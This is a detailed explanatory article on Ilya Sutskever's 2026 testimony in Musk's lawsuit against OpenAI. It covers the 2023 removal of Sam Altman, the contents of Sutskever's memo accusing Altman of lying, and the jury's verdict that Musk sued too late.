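# Ilya Sutskever's 2026 testimony on his memo against Sam Altman and his 2023 change of side

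## OpenAI's board, the five days in November 2023 and Musk's lawsuit

On 11 May 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, testified before a jury in Oakland, California, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and three days later had signed a letter demanding his return. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", as Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That testimony helped Musk. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Sutskever also said that there was never a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which helped the company.

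### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover the computing power its researchers wanted, so in March 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple, which was 100 times the investment for the first round. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

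The cap limited earnings, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Everyone who invested agreed in writing that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's later restructuring plans, has quoted a passage from the company's operating agreement that also ranked the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

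Investors could not vote out OpenAI's directors, as shareholders can in an ordinary company. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, put its share of the for-profit at 49 percent, yet it had no seat on the board. Fortune (2023) attributed the directors' freedom to dismiss Altman to this structure and quoted the charter's line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. The board had the right to replace the chief executive, but it could not stop investors from withholding money or employees from leaving, and the company needed both to carry on.

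In November 2023, OpenAI's board had three co-founders and three independent members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The co-founders were Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. The independent directors did not work at OpenAI and held no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The board chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as Altman's temporary replacement. She led the company's research, product and safety work and was not a director.

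Sutskever's vote was decisive. Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis (a Musk employee who later testified at the trial) had left the board during 2023, leaving six directors. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any one of them without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so the three independent directors could not have acted alone.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

The removal, as the board's dismissal of Altman is called here, came on a Friday and held for five days.

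- 17 November: At about noon in California the board dismissed Altman on a video call and made Murati interim chief executive. It also took the chair from Brockman, who quit that afternoon, as TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.
- 18 November: Investors pressed for Altman's return. By press accounts the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him back, but the deadline for a deal passed.
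- 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive.
- 20 November: Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research team of their own. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the staff letter, which threatened mass departures unless the board resigned and Altman returned, and Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions.
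- 21 November: The two sides reached a deal under which Altman would come back and answer to a new board of D'Angelo, the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive.
- 22 November: Altman returned as chief executive. Neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out.

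On the first day, OpenAI (2023) announced that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. "Not consistently candid" is much milder than "lying", and the board gave no example. It also did not mention the 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever had sent to the three independent directors that autumn, so employees and investors had to choose sides that weekend without seeing the evidence.

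Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. He and Altman, who rejoined in March 2024, are both on the board now, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Sutskever left the company in 2024 and started a rival AI firm, Safe Superintelligence. Murati now runs another rival, Thinking Machines Lab.

### What Musk sued over

Musk and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs, and Musk was among its largest early donors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the case, put his donations at approximately $38 million in a ruling of 15 January 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). That total included $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Accounts of Musk's November 2024 request for an injunction give a total of $44 million. The lower figure is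 safer because the judge listed it among facts that neither side disputed.

Musk left the board in February 2018, after the founders' talks about a for-profit arm and who would control it broke down. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and again that August in the federal court where the trial took place. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was suing out of sour grapes and a wish to damage a rival.

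In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers allowed four claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman to go forward, two of them for fraud. Two claims remained by the time Altman testified in May, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Microsoft was also a defendant, accused of knowingly helping with the breach.

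A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated money for the specific charitable purpose for which the donor gave it. Under the law that the judge applied, creating one requires a donor who shows an intention to create a trust, some property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk had given his money for its general purposes. Musk answered that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source (making its technology freely available) and that it would remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers held that a condition could count even if it matched what the charity already said it did, and left it to trial whether Musk had attached any. The second claim, unjust enrichment, required him to show that the defendants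 had received a benefit and unjustly kept it at someone else's expense.

Three weeks before the trial Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, listed five orders that he would ask the judge to make if he won:

1. An injunction holding the nonprofit and the company to the founding commitments on safety, open research and broad public benefit.
2. The removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the company.
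3. The surrender to the charity of the equity and other personal gains that the two men had drawn from the for-profit business.
4. The return to the charity of all other gains from that business, Microsoft's included.
5. The unwinding of the for-profit conversion itself.

Musk asked for nothing for himself. The notice contained no sum. Ruwitch and Reuters both reported the amount as $150 billion, while SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported as much as $180 billion.

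The conversion in the fifth item was a restructuring, completed in October 2025, that replaced OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the company and Microsoft roughly 27 percent. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI could therefore say that the charity had survived, with a stake it valued at about $130 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied in his closing argument that leaving money behind is no defence for a bank robber, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

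The jury did not consider remedies. Gonzalez Rogers had split the case into a first phase on liability, with the jury advising her, and a second on remedies. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that she accepted the finding.

### Why Altman's honesty mattered in a case about a charity

Because the trial depended largely on witnesses' credibility, whether Altman had misled his board in 2023 became relevant to whether Musk had attached conditions to a gift in 2016. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), written after two weeks of testimony, reported that no smoking-gun document, text message or contract had appeared. Musk relied instead on conversations, emails and his own recollection of what the other founders had told him. The judge said the trial "boils down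 to who the jurors are going to believe". If Altman habitually misled the people he worked with, a juror might more readily doubt both the assurances he had given Musk and his account of them in court.

Musk's second requested remedy, Altman's removal, was another reason. His lawyers had written that neither Altman nor Brockman was fit to be a steward of the charity. The decision to dismiss Altman was directly relevant to that claim because the directors who made it had been the charity's own board. Dupré (2026) observed in *Under Threat of Perjury* that much of the court battle centred on those few days.

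Altman rejected the portrayal. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified on 12 May (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, also tried to discredit Musk's claims during Musk's three days on the stand (Ars Technica, *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial*, 2026).

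The evidence about 2023 concerned what Altman had told directors and executives some six years after the exchanges with Musk about staying a nonprofit. It could make Altman a less believable witness or a less suitable head of a charity, but it added nothing about the terms on which Musk had donated.

### Deposition and trial testimony

Sutskever testified twice, in a deposition on 1 October 2025 and at trial on 11 May 2026. A deposition is recorded, sworn questioning before trial, which lawyers use to explore the strengths and weaknesses of the other side's case, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Definition of a Deposition*. Normally no judge or jury is present, and the questions can range well beyond what a jury will hear. At trial, the witness faces the jurors, time is short, and the judge can stop a question or strike an answer.

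Witnesses take the same oath at a deposition and at trial. If a witness changes his story at trial, the opposing lawyer can read his earlier answer back to him. A deposition can also replace live testimony when a witness does not appear. The jury watched video of Murati's deposition on 6 May.

Not everything in a deposition can go before a jury, however. *Use of Depositions in Federal Court*, by Callaghan, Sackman and Kenney, quotes the federal rule that a party may use a deposition against an opponent only to the extent that the rules of evidence would admit the same testimony given in court. This matters for second-hand evidence, a statement by someone who was told of an event but did not witness it. If Sutskever described under oath something Murati had told him, he was testifying to his memory of the conversation and was still not a witness to the event. The two sessions also differ in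 content. The figure of 52 pages for the memo, for instance, comes from the deposition.

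## Sutskever's hour on the witness stand and what the jury decided

Musk's lawyers called Sutskever on Monday 11 May, at the start of the trial's third week, and he testified for about an hour. Satya Nadella, who testified just before him, told the jury that in November 2023 he could not get clear answers from OpenAI's directors about their decision to dismiss Altman, and that there may have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Sutskever had been one of those directors. Musk's side rested its case after both men testified, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk rests case after Nadella, Sutskever testify in OpenAI trial* (2026).

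The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had announced in *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) that it would provide live audio from 4 May, so anyone could listen. But the press accounts quote Sutskever in fragments, and they sometimes attach the same words to different questions.

Sutskever confirmed that he had written a document for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later backed Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed. He also said he knew of no promise to Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

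### What Musk's lawyer drew out

Steven Molo, questioning Sutskever on Musk's behalf, raised the accusations against Altman. Sutskever confirmed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and said he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported. He had prepared the memo at the request of other directors. He also confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another. The board relied partly on the memo when it voted 4-0 to dismiss Altman, according to a Bay City News report carried by Piedmont Exedra.

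Reuters quoted Sutskever as saying in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Piedmont Exedra reported a similar phrase, about an environment not conducive to developing safe AGI, as one of the accusations in the memo. It is unclear whether Sutskever was repeating what he told the directors in 2023 or giving his opinion two and a half years later.

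Sutskever also said that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after Altman's removal and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees. He confirmed that the remaining directors had met Anthropic, a rival AI company, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" about merging with another company.

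Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever explained his change of side by saying he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Piedmont Exedra reported that when a lawyer asked why he had reversed himself, he added, "It was a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. ABC7 News applied the phrase more loosely to the whole situation, and also quoted him as saying "I simply care" and "I didn't want it to be destroyed".

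Sutskever also testified about safety research. Before he left in May 2024, OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment Team" to find technical ways of keeping extremely powerful AI safe and under control, which he called the most important work for the long term. The company disbanded the team shortly after he left. This fit Musk's argument that OpenAI had drifted from its mission, although closing a research team is not in itself a breach of a charitable trust.

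### The hostile-witness request

Gonzalez Rogers refused a request to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness, but she allowed both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

In American courts, lawyers must generally ask their own witnesses open questions, such as "What did you write about Altman?" A leading question suggests its own answer, as in "You wrote that Altman lied, didn't you?" Lawyers may ordinarily ask leading questions only of witnesses the other side has called. The federal rules make an exception for a witness who is hostile or closely identified with the opposing party. A lawyer can put a series of statements to such a witness and ask only for a yes or a no.

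Neither description fit Sutskever well. He had voted to dismiss Altman, the main defendant, but later helped bring him back, and he owned a large stake in OpenAI, which was also a defendant.

Reuters reported that Sutskever "confirmed" several points, which suggests that the lawyer supplied at least some of the wording. Such answers are sworn evidence that he accepted a description, but they are a poor guide to how he would have described Altman unprompted.

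### What OpenAI's lawyer and the judge drew out

Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, asked Sutskever about the company's early years. He had joined from Google in late 2015 after what he called "a big team effort" by Musk, Altman, Brockman and others to recruit him. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said he then regarded Musk as one of the most capable chief executives in the world. ABC7 News reported that he had turned down a $6 million annual salary at Google to make the move, and that he credited Musk with pushing him outside his comfort zone.

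Sutskever's account of 2017 was less favorable to Musk. That August, an OpenAI program beat an elite human player in a video game competition, and the founders concluded that they would need far more computing power. They discussed "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting it, some of them for-profit. Sutskever testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit structure but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. Sutskever told Eddy that a partnership or merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, "would kill a dream".

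If Musk was willing to own most of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, a juror might doubt that he had given money only on condition that it stay a nonprofit. But Musk had testified in the first week that he knew about the early for-profit discussions and that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Sutskever's evidence about the negotiations could be accurate without disproving that private reassurance.

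The same difficulty affects his most useful answer for the defence. ABC7 News reported him as saying that there was never a promise, while Courthouse News reported the narrower statement that he knew of no promise by Microsoft or Altman to Musk. A co-founder is well placed to know what the group agreed in meetings he attended, but he cannot rule out a promise that two other people made in his absence. Savitt used the broader version outside the jury's hearing, saying Sutskever's evidence was that there were "never any promises made" that could create the trust Musk described. The narrower version is safer to rely on because it is limited to what Sutskever could know.

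Gonzalez Rogers asked one question herself, about an email Eddy had brought up in which Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of success without investment from a large technology company. The judge asked Sutskever whether that was true, that is, whether the technology was at such an early stage that nobody could have made it powerful without substantial capital. "It's the difference between an ant and a cat," he answered, and then, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." According to Piedmont Exedra, the ant was OpenAI's models in 2017 and the cat was its models in 2024.

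The exchange matters because the judge herself asked the question. To decide whether to undo OpenAI's for-profit conversion, she would want to know whether the company could have built its technology without investors. It isn't clear from her question which way she was leaning.

Sutskever also gave the defence a short answer to Musk's slogan that it is not OK to steal a charity. "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," he said. That is an opinion about what the founders were trying to achieve, and a donor who had attached a condition about the structure could share that opinion and still sue.

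### His stake, his lawyers and his own company

Asked by Musk's lawyer, Sutskever said his stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $7 billion. That made him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). He said the same stake had been worth about $5 billion six months earlier, in November 2025. At the $852 billion valuation that ABC7 News gave for OpenAI, his stake is about 0.8 percent of the company.

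At his deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had a financial interest but declined, on his lawyer's advice, to say what it was worth, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. His refusal is little evidence about his honesty, since witnesses usually follow such advice and the jury eventually heard the number.

In the deposition, Sutskever also said he believed OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers at Cooley, a separate firm from the one that represented OpenAI. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and officers when a case arises from their work there, so OpenAI would have had an ordinary reason to pay. The payment would be more troubling if it depended on what he said, but there is no sign that it did. Still, Sutskever had some reason to avoid harming OpenAI, the defendant, since it was probably covering his legal costs and part of his fortune was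 in its shares.

Sutskever also had possible motives to testify against Altman and OpenAI. He runs Safe Superintelligence, which competes with OpenAI for researchers, money and computing power, and a court order breaking up OpenAI's structure could have helped his company. He was also estranged from Altman and Brockman. And he had a reputation to protect, because the removal had failed and Nadella had just called the episode "amateur city" in front of the jury. Evidence that Altman was dishonest would make Sutskever's vote to remove him look better.

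Sutskever's $7 billion stake in OpenAI is a reason to think he was sincere about the memo, though not a guarantee. He had a financial interest in Altman looking trustworthy, particularly while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he had reason not to call Altman a liar unless he believed it. Reuters described a potential listing at a trillion dollars, at which an undiluted 0.8 percent would be worth more than $8 billion. A victory for Musk could have derailed the listing.

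The argument has some force, but it is weaker for the trial testimony. A statement against one's own interest is persuasive when the speaker could have kept quiet, and Sutskever could not. The memo was already an exhibit, and he had discussed it under oath seven months earlier, so denying it would have exposed him to a charge of perjury. Confirming it added little to what Musk's lawyers already had, so it probably did little further harm to the value of his stake.

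His motives in 2023 are therefore more informative than his motives in 2026. When he sent the memo, there was no lawsuit and he had not yet founded a competitor. He was risking his position at a company he had helped build, and when the plan succeeded, the board gave Altman's job to Murati rather than to him. This is decent evidence that he believed what he wrote, but not that he was right, since he could have sincerely passed on false information from other people.

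Sutskever's $7 billion stake counts against his answer about promises. That answer protected the company, his shares and the coming sale, and Musk could fairly say that the stake made it easy for Sutskever not to remember a promise. His quarrel with Altman offsets this somewhat, as he had no personal reason to do Altman a favour. Neither motive settles the point, which depends more on the letters and emails the founders wrote before any of them had billions of dollars at stake.

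### How the two sides used him

The next day, 12 May, Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman and attacked his credibility by citing testimony from Sutskever, Murati and Toner, along with older criticism of his business career, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever's testimony was valuable because he had been a co-founder and had worked with Altman for eight years, while an outside director such as Toner had seen much less of Altman.

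In his closing argument on 14 May, Molo told the jury that Musk's $38 million in early donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's turn to a for-profit business had broken it. He argued that Microsoft's $13 billion had let Altman and Brockman enrich themselves, Bloomberg Government reported. Sutskever's evidence about lying could support the charitable trust claim only indirectly, by damaging Altman's credibility. Musk's own witness had helped the other side on the terms of the donations.

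Eddy, arguing for OpenAI, told the jurors that nobody backed Musk's account. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, she said that even "the people who work for him" and even "the mother of his children", meaning the former OpenAI director Zilis, could not support it. She added that no document corroborated his story and that his donations had come without restrictions. Sutskever's answer about promises strengthened her argument because he was a founder whom Musk had helped to recruit, and Musk's own lawyers had called him to testify. OpenAI could make this argument without defending Altman's conduct in 2023.

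During closing arguments, Molo told the jury "we are not asking for money", and Savitt objected. In the break that followed, Gonzalez Rogers and Molo had what KTVU described as a very tense exchange. The remark could have misled jurors, because Musk was asking for very large sums on the charity's behalf.

### A verdict about timing

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May before finding that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This deadline, the statute of limitations, usually starts to run when the person suing knew or should have known of the harm. The defence could point to several early warnings. Musk had taken part in the for-profit talks of 2017, Zilis had kept passing him information after he left the board in 2018, and OpenAI had announced its profit-making subsidiary in March 2019. Musk argued that Microsoft's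 $10 billion investment in 2023 had completed OpenAI's transformation. Counting from that investment would have helped him greatly, but the jury did not accept it as the starting point.

Federal judges may use an advisory jury for claims that carry no right to a jury trial. Quartz (2026) noted before the verdict that Gonzalez Rogers had final authority over liability. She could have rejected the jury's answer and ruled for Musk, but she adopted it at once, said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and added that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others. There was no second phase on remedies, so she never had to decide whether Altman was fit to run a charity.

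The jurors also did not decide whether Altman had lied to his board or to Musk. The Decoder reported that the verdict form contained their answers on the time limit and nothing on the allegations. A juror could have voted for OpenAI whether or not they believed Sutskever's memo. The quick deliberations don't show what the jurors thought of the allegations either, because they could stop once they had agreed on the dates. The verdict reflects at most on Musk's credibility, and only on the question of when he knew enough to sue.

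Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He was right that the jury had not reached the merits. But finding that a claim came too late does not imply it was otherwise valid, and no one in the case had ruled that anything was stolen.

### Appeal and later cases

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that the result would set "a precedent to loot charities", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also called Gonzalez Rogers an activist who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". She was legally responsible for the outcome, but the jurors had reached the same answer in their own deliberations.

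An appeals court looks for legal errors and generally defers to the trial court on the facts, without hearing the witnesses again. That makes it hard for Musk to overturn a finding about what he knew and when. If he did win, the case would probably return to the trial court for further proceedings, where Sutskever's evidence about Altman could matter again. The appeal itself is unlikely to settle whether that evidence was true.

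In late November 2026, news reports still gave the May verdict as the result of the case. *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, mentioned Musk's loss in Oakland but no ruling on appeal.

Musk's companies have fought OpenAI in two other cases. On 15 June a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The other case accuses Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, is due to hear the claim against OpenAI in March 2027. That claim does not depend on what OpenAI's founders promised one another.

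## How the 52-page memo was made and what it says

At trial Sutskever confirmed the memo's main accusation but said little about how he had put it together. He said much more in his deposition seven months earlier, when Molo and then Eddy questioned him with a copy of the memo, Exhibit 19, in front of him. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains 27 pages of excerpts from a transcript that ran past page 350, so it reveals only parts of the memo.

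### From private conversations to a request for screenshots

Sutskever accused Altman in conversation before he wrote anything down for the directors. According to Robertson and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026), Toner testified that it started when Sutskever approached her and said he had serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023. He went on to discuss Altman with all three independent directors. He told them the view he later put on the memo's first page, and they said they were concerned.

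The request for evidence followed those talks. When Molo asked which director had made it, Sutskever said it was "most likely Adam D'Angelo", then said it might have been all three together. He could not remember the date or the exact words, but as best he could recall, D'Angelo had asked him whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever brought the accusation, and the three independent directors asked him to back it up. Reuters is right that he prepared the document at the board's request, but that wording could suggest that the directors raised the accusation or that all six board members were involved. Sutskever was talking only to the independent directors and sent nothing to Altman or Brockman.

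Most of the screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati, who worked closely with Altman. Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" about what he included. He aimed to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". No single item had to be damning, but the picture depended on the accuracy of evidence that had nearly all come through Murati.

Sutskever thought he had probably shown Murati the finished memo, though he didn't definitely remember doing so, and he said he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. Throughout the deposition he accepted that the memo was his, and he described Murati as supplying material for it, not writing it. His testimony therefore doesn't support the suggestion of co-authors in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, which described him as having "assisted" in drafting a memo.

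### Sending it without Altman's knowledge

Sutskever sent the memo by what Molo called "a form of a disappearing email", which the recipient can open only for a limited time. He said he was worried that the memo would leak. When Molo asked what he thought would happen if it did, he answered only that it was "a generalized concern".

Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Keeping them from Altman was consistent with what Sutskever was telling the directors, since anyone who believed that Altman manipulated his colleagues had a reason not to warn him. But it also meant that the directors weighed the accusations and voted without hearing Altman's side.

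Molo asked whether Sutskever had wanted the directors to act. Sutskever replied that he had wanted them to be aware of what he wrote, but that he thought action was appropriate. The action he named was "termination."

Sutskever wrote the memo to argue for a conclusion he had already reached, so he probably picked evidence that supported it. He did give the directors some way to check his claims by suggesting, at several points, people they might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, who both worked on research at OpenAI.

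### The accusations, section by section

The lawyers referred to the memo's pages by the numbers stamped on the copy. Eddy called page 529 "the second page in", so the 52 pages probably ran from 528 to 579. That range shows roughly where each section she and Molo discussed falls in the memo.

On the memo's first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and pits them against one another. Fortune reported that he also described a resulting loss of trust and productivity.

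On the second page, Sutskever alleged that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman previously ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour: creating chaos, starting lots of new projects and setting people against each other. He attributed this to a conversation between Murati and Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. If true, it would suggest that Altman had behaved this way before OpenAI and was unlikely to change. On the same page, Sutskever wrote that Brockman, too, had been "essentially fired" from an earlier employer, the payments company Stripe.

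The section on about the fourth page was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB, or Deployment Safety Board, was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. Jason was Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive who Sutskever believed was the company's general counsel. The dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4.

The published pages of Sutskever's deposition contain only part of the allegation, but McCauley's deposition supplies most of the rest. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a lawyer asking McCauley about Altman's "misrepresentation" that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. McCauley agreed that this was one of the incidents behind the removal and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". She was probably describing the screenshots in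 this section. The combined accusation is that Altman told Murati the company's lawyers had said the model could skip the review, when Kwon had not said so. This is the most concrete charge in the published excerpts, because Kwon could have confirmed or denied it.

A section about a quarter of the way into the memo was called "Pitting People Against Each Other", and its first example was "Daniela versus Mira". Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario had worked at OpenAI before they left and co-founded Anthropic. Sutskever said he had heard from Murati that Altman set the two women against each other, but the excerpts don't include details of how he did so.

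The second example, "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", is clearer. Sutskever wrote that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and that Altman had not taken a firm position. Eddy asked why Sutskever was faulting Altman for something Amodei had wanted. Sutskever replied that he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He did not know precisely what the conditions were, but he felt that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

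Altman's alleged offence in that dispute was indecision, not lying. The dispute was also at least two years old when Sutskever wrote the memo, since Anthropic dates from 2021. On the next page he named a witness, Peter Welinder, a product executive at OpenAI.

Jakub Pachocki was a research leader who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. Sutskever's summary of the episode involving Pachocki, on about page 21, combined all three of the opening charges. He wrote that Altman had lied, undermined both Murati and Sutskever, and pitted Pachocki against Sutskever.

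Eddy asked what the lie was. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things" about how OpenAI would be run. She asked whether he had perceived that as lying, and his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questioning bordered on harassment. Eddy moved on without an answer. It was a good question, because a manager who gives two rivals different accounts may be deceiving them, but he may also have changed his mind between conversations or told each man what he wanted to hear. We can't tell from the excerpts how many of the memo's "lies" were of this kind.

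"Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" appears on about page 37. Murati had criticised Altman's management, and Sutskever included a screenshot of her review of Altman. He wrote that Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, had attended meetings between Altman and Murati. A few pages later he reproduced text messages between Altman and Brockman, which he believed Murati had given him. Sutskever alleged that Altman retaliated against Murati for her criticism. The excerpts do not show how, though "subtle" suggests something less open than a demotion.

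Sutskever said at trial that he supported Altman's removal because an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help anyone reach "any grand goal", WIRED reported. He argued that people building a dangerous technology need to be able to rely on what their chief executive tells them. That explains why a memo from a chief scientist concerned with AGI safety contained so much about office politics. Apart from the safety board section, though, the published passages are about Altman's treatment of colleagues, and none mentions a model that harmed anyone or money that went missing.

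### The second memo, on Brockman

Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Greg Brockman and sent it to the board, though presumably not to Brockman, who chaired it. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" until Altman's removal, according to WIRED. Sutskever therefore risked one of his closest working relationships by writing the memo, which is some evidence that he meant what he wrote. The memo also shows that he objected to how the company's two top leaders behaved, not just Altman.

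The published deposition does not include Sutskever's accusations against Brockman. Molo asked whether the memo still existed, and Sutskever answered that "various lawyers" had copies. When Molo asked which ones, Agnolucci told Sutskever not to answer about any documents he might have given his own lawyers. She was relying on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. Molo objected that giving documents to a lawyer does not make them privileged, which is generally right. Sutskever then said that his own lawyers had a copy, and Agnolucci told him not to reveal anything he had learned from them about who else might have one. That instruction covered what lawyers had told their client, which the privilege normally protects.

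The argument resumed at the end of the day. Molo said his side had learned of the Brockman memo only that day and that nobody had handed it over. Agnolucci answered that press reports and one of Molo's own exhibits had mentioned it, and that his team had never asked for it. Molo wanted to keep the deposition open, but Agnolucci refused to bring Sutskever back.

### Length, and how much of the text is public

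The figure of 52 pages comes from Molo, who had the exhibit with him when he called it "your 52-page memo". Sutskever did not correct him. In April 2026 The New Yorker put the material at about 70 pages. Molo asked about Ronan Farrow's article in that magazine when he cross-examined Altman, and OpenAI's lawyers objected to the question, according to Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026).

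The two page counts may be for different material. The larger one may cover both memos, in which case the one on Brockman would be about 18 pages long, or it may include supporting material that was not part of Exhibit 19. No direct evidence supports either explanation. For the memo about Altman, 52 is the better figure because it is the length of a specific document that the witness had in front of him.

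No full copy of that document appears to be public. Sutskever's lawyers had designated the deposition "attorneys' eyes only", which normally stops even the parties from reading a document. They had also agreed with the other side that every copy of Exhibit 19 would be returned within three days. Musk's lawyers had three copies and said they would return them. OpenAI's lawyers had one and wanted to discuss keeping it for the case.

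Heath reported that the court later unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of several depositions. More documents came out once the trial began. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists nine exhibits released on 29 April, nearly all from OpenAI's founding years, and the memo is not among them. The memo was numbered 19 at the deposition, but trial exhibits are numbered separately, so that number doesn't show whether the jury received it. Press accounts of 11 May report Sutskever's answers about the memo but don't make clear whether jurors saw the whole text.

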